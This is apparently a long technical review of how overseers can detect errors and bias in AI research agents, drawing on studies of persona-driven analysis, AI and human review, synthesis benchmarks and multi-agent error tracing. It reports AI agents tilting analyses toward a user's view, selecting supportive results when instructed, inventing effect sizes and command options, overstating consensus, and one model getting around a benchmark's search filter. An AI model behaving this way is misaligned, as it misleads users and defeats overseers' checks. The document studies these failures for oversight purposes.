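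The auditor rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, which narrowed the gap between personas without closing it. In just under 1% of analyses, the analyst confused the direction of the effect, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when its estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not catch these simple mistakes consistently, but a short script that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis did. At least one part of a conclusion is therefore as easy to check as a citation.

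### Exploration and selection

A user may have an opinion without asking for a particular answer. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested this weaker influence in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, using four questions: immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, such as one who believed that immigration undermines support for welfare and one who believed that it doesn't. Both prompts ended by telling the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

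Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with access to the results of earlier rounds. It then chose one of its 100 models to report. Twenty agents per persona on four questions produced 160 reports.

For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used the same surveys as Breznau and colleagues, so they could compare the agents with human teams. They measured the estimated change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point.

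| Analysts | Gap between the two sides' average estimates |
|---|---|
| 42 human teams | 0.028 |
| AI agents, real data | 0.020 |
| AI agents, scrambled data | 0.008 |

A gap of 0.020 means that the pro-immigration agents' estimates were 2 percentage points higher on average, which is about 72% of the human gap. The comparison is rough, because Miao and colleagues classed a human team as anti-immigration if it had strongly believed the hypothesis beforehand, whereas the AI personas also held political views about immigration law. The human gap also depends on how the data are analysed. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' beliefs and their results, but Borjas and Breznau found one when they reanalysed the same study in 2026.

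Miao and colleagues made the scrambled data by shuffling the immigration figures at random among about 107 combinations of country and survey year. This destroyed any real connection with attitudes to welfare, yet the two sides still reached opposing conclusions. The gap of 0.008 must therefore have come from the agents' choices.

The agents also exaggerated how confidently the two sides disagreed. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a large one makes a result look certain. The gap between the two sides' z-statistics was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. A reader would have seen two confident groups of agents contradicting each other, while the human teams were much more tentative.

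Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see when the two sides' results diverged. In the first round, the two sides' average results were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap widened as each side tried different kinds of model, and again when each agent picked its final model. Miao and colleagues call these steps exploration and selection, and both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

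The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration worked. Some models used the stock of immigrants, meaning the share of the population born abroad, and others used the yearly flow. Both measures are defensible. With other choices held equal, using flows raised the odds of a positive estimate about fivefold, and using stocks cut them to about a ninth. Pro-immigration agents' odds of using flows were about twice those of anti-immigration agents.

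The agents' notes show the same pattern in their reasoning. Two agents with opposite personas each fitted a simple model and got almost the same small negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent sign that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted the estimate, and planned a more elaborate model. This objection was statistically reasonable, and the anti-immigration agent could have raised it too, but it had no reason to doubt a result it expected.

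Exploration and selection correspond to the two ways to mislead in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. The overseer can detect selection from a log of all 100 models, but would also need the log of an agent that started from a different view to detect one-sided exploration.

### Reviews of the finished analyses

Miao and colleagues then tested whether reviewers could find errors in the analyses. An AI agent first checked each final script and repaired any faulty statistical methods. A different company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), with similar rates for the two sides. The results above come only from the analyses that passed.

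Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged a random sample of 40 analyses, with three reviewers for each. They didn't know that an AI agent had written the analyses or which persona it had. At least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis in 31 of the 40 cases.

These pass rates don't show that the reviewers were careless. Their instructions said that an analysis only had to be one a competent researcher could defend, and that choosing a different reasonable measure was not a mistake. They saw a structured summary of the chosen model, much like a paper's methods section, but not the 99 models the agent had rejected. They were asked whether the analysis was acceptable, and the summary contained no evidence about whether the agent had picked it for its result.

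The reviewers also disagreed about which analyses were bad. The AI reviewer and the human majority gave the same verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Two reviewers who each passed three analyses in four at random would agree about 62% of the time. On the measure that Miao and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.52 between the AI reviewer and the human majority and only 0.30 among the human reviewers. If an overseer sends a finished analysis to a single reviewer, the verdict therefore depends heavily on which reviewer is chosen.

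### The same estimates with a different verdict

A second experiment on the immigration data found that stated beliefs had almost no effect. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. When they told the agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 for both. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be chance.

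The designs differ enough to explain much of the conflict with Miao and colleagues. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with no stated belief, and averaged all the models in each run. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, reminded the agents of their perspective in every round, and looked at the one model each agent chose to report. The gap between their two belief groups was close to zero in the first round and grew through repeated searching and the final choice, so a study without those two steps could miss most of it. The two experiments also used different AI models. Neither experiment shows that a user's opinions always bias an AI analyst, or that they never do.

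Alizadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Codex hardly changed, but Claude Code went from supporting the hypothesis in two of 20 runs to supporting it in 18. Yet Claude Code's estimates were nearly the same as before. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

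This is probably about as pure a case of synthesis error as an experiment can produce. An overseer could rerun the code, confirm every estimate and find nothing wrong, because the change came in the step from the estimates to the written conclusion.

That step needs a rule, and in many of its ordinary runs Claude Code wrote one down before it saw any results. One such rule was to declare support only if at least four of six policies showed a significant negative effect. Under the new instruction, 12 of its 20 plans contained no such rule, compared with nine before. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent reached its new verdicts by avoiding rules rather than relaxing them. Their counts support this only in part, because even if all 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight with a rule must have supported it too. A written rule therefore didn't ensure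 an honest verdict, although it gave the overseer something to check.

### Peer review among AI analysts

A pipeline might let its analysts criticise one another before anyone relies on their conclusions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 150 Claude Code agents without personas, following the design of an earlier study with 164 human finance teams. Each agent received ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market and tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed.

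The agents disagreed anyway, often because of one choice. Those that measured volume in dollars found it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true, since the price of a share rose over the decade. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. All of those estimates were statistically significant, so someone who read only one report would have had no hint that another analyst had found the opposite.

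Two AI reviewers then rated each report and wrote criticisms, and the agents revised their work. Many changed their approach in response, and 42% changed a measure. But the spread of the estimates (the range containing the middle half) changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

In a third stage, the agents read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised again. The spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same type of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had made a convincing argument for one measure, the agents should have moved in one direction.

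Gao and Xiao tested only one round of review with simple prompts, and they note that a more elaborate system might do better. Still, their study and that of Miao and colleagues together show that reviewers of finished analyses passed reports with opposite conclusions, and that written criticism changed the analyses without bringing them closer together. Agents that can read one another's reports may come to agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

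AI analysts can also agree because they tend to choose the same methods. When asked about market efficiency, 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents used one standard measure, and all of the Claude Opus agents used another. All 150 agents estimated change with the same type of trend regression. In the human study, 58% of teams used a different approach. No agent tried it, although the wording of the instructions may have steered them away from it. An overseer who runs one model many times will therefore probably see less disagreement than reasonable choices of method would produce.

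### How far the results carry over

In the persona experiments, the researchers wrote the attitudes into the prompt, so they could show that the attitude caused the change, but not how often real users or ordinary training produce such an attitude. Gao and Xiao's agents disagreed without being assigned an attitude, so disagreement doesn't depend on personas, though its tilt towards a preferred answer might.

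All of these analysts worked on tables of numbers, whereas a deep research system mostly reads documents. Like the analysts, an orchestrator explores when it decides what its subagents should look for, and it selects when it decides which findings belong in the report. But it seldom fits a hundred models or states a precise quantity to estimate. It also has to weigh sources that differ in quality, which an analyst with a single dataset doesn't. Only tests on research reports can show whether the spread among them is larger or smaller than in these studies.

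Disagreement also doesn't identify who is wrong, but it can set a minimum for the number of errors. Among the human conclusions on immigration, 54 rejected the hypothesis and 23 supported it. If the hypothesis is simply true or false, at least 23 of those 77 conclusions (30%) were wrong, and possibly 54 were. Engzell's objection weakens that assumption, because some teams may have correctly answered different questions. The scrambled data avoid this problem because the researchers had removed the real relationship themselves, so any consistent gap between the two sides was an error. Tests with known answers are the most reliable way to measure synthesis errors, but they are hard to build for questions that people need answered.

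### Verified data and one finished report

An overseer who verified the data and read one report would have found little wrong with most of the analyses in these experiments. The report's margin of error covers chance variation in the data but not the analyst's choices. On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 models that had passed review, and the middle 95% of the models' estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical model's 95% confidence interval. They propose using such a collection to judge how unusual a reported result is, but a single report gives its reader only the narrower interval.

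The overseer also can't tell how many reports came before this one. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of ordinary runs. Someone who wanted that answer could run the agent 20 times with a neutral prompt and have an 88% chance of getting at least one supportive report. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, this would cost about $34. The agent would have followed an honest prompt every time, and the person would have acted dishonestly only afterwards, by discarding the other reports.

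Seeing how an analysis was done can expose some of this. Bertran and colleagues' auditor read full transcripts and rejected the strong confirmation-seeking runs more than twice as often as the standard ones. In Miao and colleagues' study, reviewers read only summaries and approved analyses on both sides at about the same rate. The comparison isn't clean, because only Bertran and colleagues told analysts to search for support, and such searches leave obvious traces. But a reviewer with only a summary could not have seen those traces.

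Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts alongside their code and data. That would reveal an instruction to find support, but not 19 discarded runs that used a neutral prompt. As with Milgrom's salesman, who shows the best few of his N results, the overseer needs to know N, here the total number of runs. That number has to come from a record that the person submitting the report can't edit.

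## Benchmarks that separate finding evidence from drawing conclusions

Kosmos is an AI system that gathers evidence and draws conclusions from it in a single run of up to 12 hours. Edison Scientific released it in November 2025. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research goal. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks to analyse the data or search the literature, and it saves summaries of the results in a shared store that guides the next cycle. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. It then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

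An overseer can therefore trace every statement, but some may still be wrong. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked scientists to judge them. The scientists could not see the code or papers behind a statement and had to reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

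| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |

If the type of statement made no difference, a gap this large between the synthesis statements and the rest would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the statements as independent, but they came from only three reports, and one bad report could account for much of the gap.

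The scientists also, in effect, judged the synthesis statements by a different standard. They could check an analysis by rerunning it, or a citation by looking up the paper, but when a statement interprets a result in light of the literature, one expert may find it reasonable and another excessive. Some of the eight rejected statements may have been matters of opinion. Still, the evaluators noticed that Kosmos tended to overstate its claims, and Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable ones.

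A typical discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims. At the overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five would be wrong, and the citations would not show which ones.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) retested three hypotheses that Kosmos had drawn from public data on radiation. They compared each result with what randomly chosen genes would give.

- Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. Across four cell lines the correlation was weakly negative, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat called this hypothesis false.
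- A 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer ranked patients better than about 98% of random scores did. But 37% of random scores had at least as large an effect on risk, so they called this result uncertain.
- Kosmos named two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched, and they called it well supported.

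The verdict on CDO1 is too favorable. The retest used the same data as Kosmos, and 0.39% of 20,000 genes is 78 genes. If Kosmos picked CDO1 for its unusually high correlation, CDO1 would stand out from random genes whether or not the link was real. Determining whether the link is real requires new data.

### Cochrane's conclusions as an answer key

Three reports and three hypotheses are a small sample. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a much larger test built from Cochrane's systematic reviews. A language model turns each review's stated objective into a question, and the review's conclusions serve as the reference answer. The benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026 and grows every month as Cochrane publishes new reviews.

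To score an agent, software splits its conclusion into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. "Drug X may slightly reduce strokes but increases bleeding" contains two. An AI judge labels each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. The judge then checks which facts in the review's conclusions the agent's conclusion covers.

precision = (S/n) × (1 − C/n)

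recall = R/m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The agent's conclusion has n facts, of which the review supports S and contradicts C. The authors' conclusions have m facts, of which the agent covers R. Precision is (S/n) × (1 − C/n), and recall is R/m. If an agent writes 20 facts about a drug, and the review supports 12 and contradicts 2, its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it also covers 5 of the authors' 10 facts, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.52. A contradicted fact lowers precision more than an irrelevant one, because it reduces both factors.

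An agent with web access could look up the Cochrane review, so Jung and colleagues put a filter between the agent and its search tools. The filter blocks Cochrane's own pages, other pages that mention Cochrane or the review's title, and search results dated after the review. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it removed something from 82% of Google searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by recalling a review's identifier from memory and fetching the text from a different database. Jung and colleagues then blocked that route.

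The main test used 268 reviews that appeared after the training data of the main models ended.

| System | F1 without search | F1 with search | F1 with search and the review hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best filtered score, 0.337, but GPT-5.1 scored almost as high without searching. None of the three general models gained noticeably from searching once the filter hid the review. They may have remembered many of the underlying trials, or an earlier version of the review, from training. They may also have found useful evidence and failed to use it. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

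Newer models score higher, but most only slightly. In the benchmark's September 2026 round, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol scored 0.411 with the filter on, while six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. That round used 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, so its scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

Jung and colleagues also submitted the published conclusions of 100 reviews as if an agent had written them. These scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring software deducts little from a correct answer. Nobody has measured how a second team of experts would score if they reviewed the same question. They would choose different facts to mention and might disagree about some of them, so the gap between the best model's 0.411 and 0.95 overstates how far that model is from an independent human team, possibly by a lot.

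### When a fact is missing from the review

In the filtered test, the reviews supported 45.0% of the facts that o3-deep-research wrote and contradicted 6.3%. The other 48.7% were neither supported nor contradicted, and they accounted for most of its loss of precision.

A fact can be missing from a review even if the agent did nothing wrong. The agent may have found a good trial that the reviewers missed, or added background that they thought too obvious to state. The AI judge is also given only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it would label a side effect described only in the full review as unsupported. This last problem seems fairly small, because doctors with access to the full reviews still found that 56 of a sample of 129 facts were neither supported nor contradicted by the review.

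A fact missing from the Cochrane review is not always harmless, since an invented effect size would be missing too. The label "not supported" means only that the review can't be used to determine whether the fact is correct. Someone has to check the agent's own sources to find out.

On points the reviews addressed, 88% of what o3-deep-research wrote agreed with them. This figure is much higher than the model's F1 of 0.337 because it leaves out absent facts. But the model's conclusions averaged about 30 facts each, and 73% of the conclusions contained at least one contradiction. For a doctor deciding whether to prescribe drug X, one wrong fact about the direction of the effect could outweigh 29 correct ones.

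Even when an agent's conclusion seems to contradict a review, whether it is wrong can be debatable. When asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early open surgery had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Jung and colleagues present this as a reversed effect, but the agent's sentence is only about early open surgery, while the review's is about a wider group of operations. The agent might have reported its trials correctly and still have answered the wrong question. In a clearer example from Jung and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents heart disease, but the reviewers had rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty.

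Omissions are easier to interpret. The authors' conclusions contained about ten facts per review, presumably chosen because they mattered. With the filter on, o3-deep-research covered 31.5% of them. Some of the rest may have been routine calls for more research, but a report that leaves out two thirds of the experts' main points is probably missing something a reader needs.

### Where the agents went wrong

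A low F1 does not show whether an agent failed to find the evidence or misused it, so Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs. They found synthesis failures in 18 and failures of retrieval or source selection in 6, so at least four logs had both. Agents turned evidence that was "very uncertain" into claims that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. The agents also reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

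The count of 18 is good evidence that synthesis often fails. The count of 6 is less convincing as a measure of gathering errors, because a reader can spot a misquoted source in a log but not a trial that the agent never found. Jung and colleagues mention that even the stronger models covered the evidence incompletely, but the retrieval failures they describe are choosing older studies over better ones and using studies outside the scope of the question. Repeating each search might have revealed more than six gathering errors.

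They also put the 268 questions to three products that people already use, with no filter.

| Product | F1 | Conclusions with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56% |
| OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians | 0.522 | 51% |

Jung and colleagues infer that unreliable synthesis caused these failures, since the published answer was available online. But a product can have access to a page without reading it. To separate the two stages properly, an experimenter has to control what evidence the model receives.

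### Handing the model the right evidence

In a test with oracle retrieval, the experimenter gives the model the correct evidence, so any errors are not failures to find it. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) did this with 81 published meta-analyses. The model received the title of a meta-analysis and the abstracts of all the studies in it, typically about 11, and wrote a conclusion. Three AI judges compared the model's conclusion with the published one and scored the model's from 0 to 5.

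The same models also worked from the title alone, from memory with step-by-step reasoning, and from abstracts they retrieved from a collection of 25,000. In a final condition, Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the correct abstracts, so that a study that had reported a benefit now reported none.

| Evidence supplied | Gemini Flash 2.5 | O4 Mini | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
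| Memory, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.90 | 2.70 | 1.77 |
| Retrieved abstracts, ten per search | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.31 |
| Correct abstracts | 3.16 | 2.79 | 2.58 |
| Negated abstracts | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Gemini scored no higher with perfect evidence than with the evidence it had retrieved, while Gemma, a weaker model, gained about a quarter of a point. But the search was easy, because most of the other abstracts in the collection were from random papers on unrelated subjects. On the open web, a search for trials of drug X also turns up reviews, protocols, and trials in the wrong patients.

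With the correct abstracts, Gemini still scored almost two points below full marks. Details that appear only in the full papers could explain some of that shortfall. Ha and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only meta-analyses whose conclusions could be inferred from the abstracts. They had Gemini Flash 2.5 make that judgment, which may have favoured questions that suited Gemini. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may score higher.

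When the abstracts were negated, every model wrote a coherent false conclusion and scored lower than it had with only the title. Ha and colleagues call this a critical failure to reject misinformation. That is harsh, because a synthesizer should follow its evidence, and here all the evidence pointed the same way. A model that overruled 11 studies because of what it learned in training would be dangerous in other settings, such as when new trials overturn an old belief. A fairer test would negate two or three of the 11 abstracts and check whether the model detects the conflict.

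The result still matters for an overseer because none of these models guarded against bad evidence, so an error in gathering is likely to pass into the conclusion. Checks on gathering protect against this. Ha and colleagues also found that Gemini's conclusions scored 0.855 on a standard measure of text similarity when it was given correct abstracts and 0.845 when it was given negated ones. An overseer who used this measure to compare a report with a trusted answer would hardly notice if the report reached the opposite conclusion.

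### What happens between finding a study and using it

*MedMeta* scores the conclusion as a whole, whereas *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) follows individual studies through the pipeline. The researchers collected 422 meta-analyses from the Nature family of journals, set aside 86 for testing, and recorded which studies the human reviewers had included. An AI system had to search a shared collection of 140,585 articles, decide which met the eligibility rules, and write a report listing them. The collection contained many near misses, such as trials of the right drug with the wrong comparison group.

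In the simplest workflow, GPT-5.4 received the titles and abstracts of the 200 top-ranked articles and wrote a report in one step. Those 200 contained 91.7% of the articles the human reviewers had used, but the reports listed only 48.4%. When Xie and colleagues supplied only the correct articles, the reports listed 48.0% of them.

They also tested GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that searches repeatedly before it writes. They improved its search by moving the correct articles to the top of the ranking.

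| Workflow | Search results | Correct articles retrieved | Correct articles listed in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Ordinary | 91.7% | 48.4% |
| One step | Correct articles first | 100% | 48.6% |
| One step | Correct articles only | 100% | 48.0% |
| GPT-Researcher | Ordinary | 72.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | Correct articles first | 93.6% | 48.8% |

About half of GPT-Researcher's improvement with better search came from retrieving more of the correct articles, and the other half came from listing more of those it retrieved. With ordinary results, it listed roughly 42% of the correct articles it had retrieved (30.3 divided by 72.3). When the correct articles came first in the results, it listed about 52%, perhaps because they were no longer scattered among near misses. Had that share stayed at 42%, retrieving more would have raised the final figure only to about 39%.

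The one-step workflow had a different problem, which was that GPT-5.4 left out eligible studies that were available to it. Its reports listed about a dozen articles on average, while the human reviewers' lists had 19.5 that Xie and colleagues could match to the collection. The shorter lists explain only part of the loss. With the correct articles ranked first, listing the top 12 would have included 74.4% of them, far more than GPT-5.4 did.

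In some cases it may have had good reason, since an abstract often doesn't give enough detail to show whether a study is eligible. A report can also reach the right conclusion without listing every study. Dropping trials A and B would barely change the combined result for drug X, but dropping trial C would change it completely. All three omissions count equally in this score.

Xie and colleagues scored the conclusions separately, by whether a report gave the same direction (positive, negative or mixed) as the published meta-analysis. Across 12 combinations of model, workflow and search method, 51% to 62% of reports matched. Finding more of the right studies did not clearly lead to better conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the published direction in 59.3% of cases with the weakest search method and 51.2% with the strongest, a difference of seven reports out of 86 that may be due to chance.

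### A literature that an expert already knew

Answer keys made from published conclusions can't capture everything an expert would notice in a report. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a literature that one of the researchers had already reviewed by hand: 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe.

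Five AI tools searched for these articles. Each found between 7 and 42, and together they found 57. Much of the shortfall came from a lack of subscription access, which an overseer can fix, rather than from the models' abilities. When the researchers logged in to a university library, OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79.

Next, three tools received all 102 articles and filled in a database about them. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code was word for word. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discussed the plume in depth, but they classed between 40% and 79% of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing as substantial discussions. A script could confirm the quotations but could not have detected that the tools were overrating dozens of minor articles, which is the first step towards weighting them wrongly.

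Each of the three tools then wrote a synthesis. Two experts rated the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Expert A was the lead author of the original review, and expert B had not worked on it.

| Tool | Articles cited | A: accuracy | A: insight | B: accuracy | B: insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 41 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 27 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
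| Claude Code | 79 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. Expert B's ratings fit that conclusion, but Expert A's rating of 4.2 for the insight in Claude Code's synthesis does not. With two raters and one topic, it is impossible to tell whose view is more typical.

The experts agreed more about overconfidence. The prompt forbade the tools to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, yet NotebookLM's synthesis claimed "absolute consensus" on one point. Another synthesis described the plume as warm and moist. Several of the 102 articles say this, but in the original definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The sentence would have passed a citation check because the error was already in the literature.

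The researchers partly blame their own instructions. Every rule in the prompt penalised unsupported statements, and none rewarded a justified interpretation, so the tools may have avoided interpretation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this if citing and interpreting compete for effort. But the researchers tried only one synthesis prompt, so they can't show that a different one would have produced more insight.

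### Which stage limits quality

These studies give conflicting answers. Jung and colleagues attribute most failures to synthesis. Al Kalbani and colleagues found that access limited the search, but that complete access did not produce a good synthesis. Ha and colleagues recommend better retrieval over specialised medical models, even though their best model gained nothing from perfect retrieval. Xie and colleagues found that the answer changed with the workflow.

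Which stage is weaker depends on how good the other already is. GPT-Researcher missed more than a quarter of the correct articles and had much to gain from a better search, while the one-step workflow missed only 8% and had almost nothing to gain. An overseer can't assume that the weaker stage in one system is also the weaker one in another system, or even in the next version of the same system, without measuring both stages again.

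The studies also differ on where gathering ends. Systematic reviewers treat the selection of studies as part of gathering, but in the one-step workflow the model that writes the conclusion also selects the studies, so a dropped study is an omission by the synthesizer. Xie and colleagues built another workflow that screens each article before any writing begins. It retrieved 79.3% of the correct articles, rejected about half of those during screening, and listed every article that passed. Its final lists were no more complete than those of the one-step workflow, but it recorded each decision, so an overseer could find a wrongly rejected trial without judging the conclusion.

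None of these benchmarks measures how often a conclusion is wrong when the evidence behind it is sound, which is the number the earlier arithmetic requires. *MedMeta* comes closest because it scores conclusions drawn from the correct studies, but an average of 3.16 out of 5 could mean that most conclusions were slightly off or that a third were badly wrong. Its answer key also consists of conclusions that people wrote, and surveys have found spin in the conclusions of many published reviews. A model that weighed the evidence better than the original authors would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

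## Tracing errors in AI reports back to the agent that made them

When a report contains a faulty sentence, the system's developers need to know which agent to fix, and a score for the whole report won't show them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences through three open-source deep research systems by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received.

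The systems were Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 they were the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. Broadly, searchers condense web pages, researcher agents write notes with citations, and an orchestrator produces the final report.

### Testing a single agent

Suppose an orchestrator receives two notes about trial C of drug X. One reports 240 strokes on the drug and 246 on placebo, and cites the journal article. The other reports that a fifth of the patients stopped taking the drug, and cites the trial's registry page. The orchestrator cites both sources and writes, "Trial C recorded 240 strokes on drug X and 246 on placebo, although a fifth of the patients stopped taking the drug."

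A judge model, GPT-5 mini, tests this sentence in four steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the notes that supports the sentence. If the passages don't cover the whole sentence, the verdict is *hallucination*. This would happen if neither note covered the patients who stopped.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the verdict is *uncited input reliance*. This would happen if the second note had no source.
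3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the verdict is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence repeats. If these don't support the whole sentence, the verdict is *insufficient citations*. This would happen if the orchestrator cited only the journal article.

The example passes all four steps, but this shows only that the orchestrator handled its notes properly. If the registry page gives a tenth instead of a fifth, the sentence is false, but another agent introduced the error.

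The judge applies a simpler test to snippets copied word for word from a page. It checks whether the page supports the snippet, because quoting a passage out of context can change its meaning.

### Following a fault backwards

The judge starts with the finished report and checks each sentence that needs a citation against the pages it cites. If the pages don't support the sentence, the judge tests the agent that wrote it. If that agent made a mistake, the judge attributes the error to it and stops tracing. Otherwise, the judge tests the agents that wrote the supporting passages, and keeps moving back this way until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

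In the example, the orchestrator passes the check because the note it used gave the figure as a fifth. The researcher agent also passes because it copied the figure from a search summary. The summary does not match the registry page, so the error is attributed to the searcher.

Hirsch and colleagues found an unsupported claim that had passed from one agent to another in a report about the US Space Force. A search summary included a commitment to share tracking data with civilian users, which appeared in none of the pages it summarised. The researcher agent repeated the claim and linked to the pages. The orchestrator then wrote of plans to put the data into shared databases, citing three real articles that did not contain the claim.

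In another chain, a researcher agent invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including command options that were not in the official documentation. The orchestrator condensed this into a vague phrase about "scheduled bounds on node pools" and kept the citation. As in the key judgments on Iraq, condensing the claim removed the details that might have made a reader suspicious.

### Results for three systems

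Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 tasks. They sampled up to ten of each agent's sentences per task to measure how often it erred. They then traced the faulty sentences in the final reports back to the agents that made the errors.

| System | Agent | Sampled output with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
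| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets | 6.4% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
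| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | 0% |

Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's figure is low partly because of a formatting fault: its reports sometimes cite internal notes by identifiers that mean nothing to a reader, and the judge ignored those citations.

In AI-Q, the researcher agents erred more than twice as often as the orchestrator but got far less of the blame. The gap can be this large because the error rate covers everything an agent writes, including notes that the orchestrator never uses, while blame is assigned only for faulty sentences in the final report, all of which the orchestrator wrote.

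In the published figures, about 41% of the sentences needing a citation in AI-Q's reports failed the check. Multiplying this by the shares of blame gives a rough estimate that the orchestrator caused the failure in about 35% of all such sentences, close to its error rate in the sample. The researcher agents caused it in about 6%, even though 70.8% of their own sentences contained a mistake. The orchestrator may have picked the better parts of their notes, or the cited pages may have supported some claims that were marked wrong when the researcher agent was tested.

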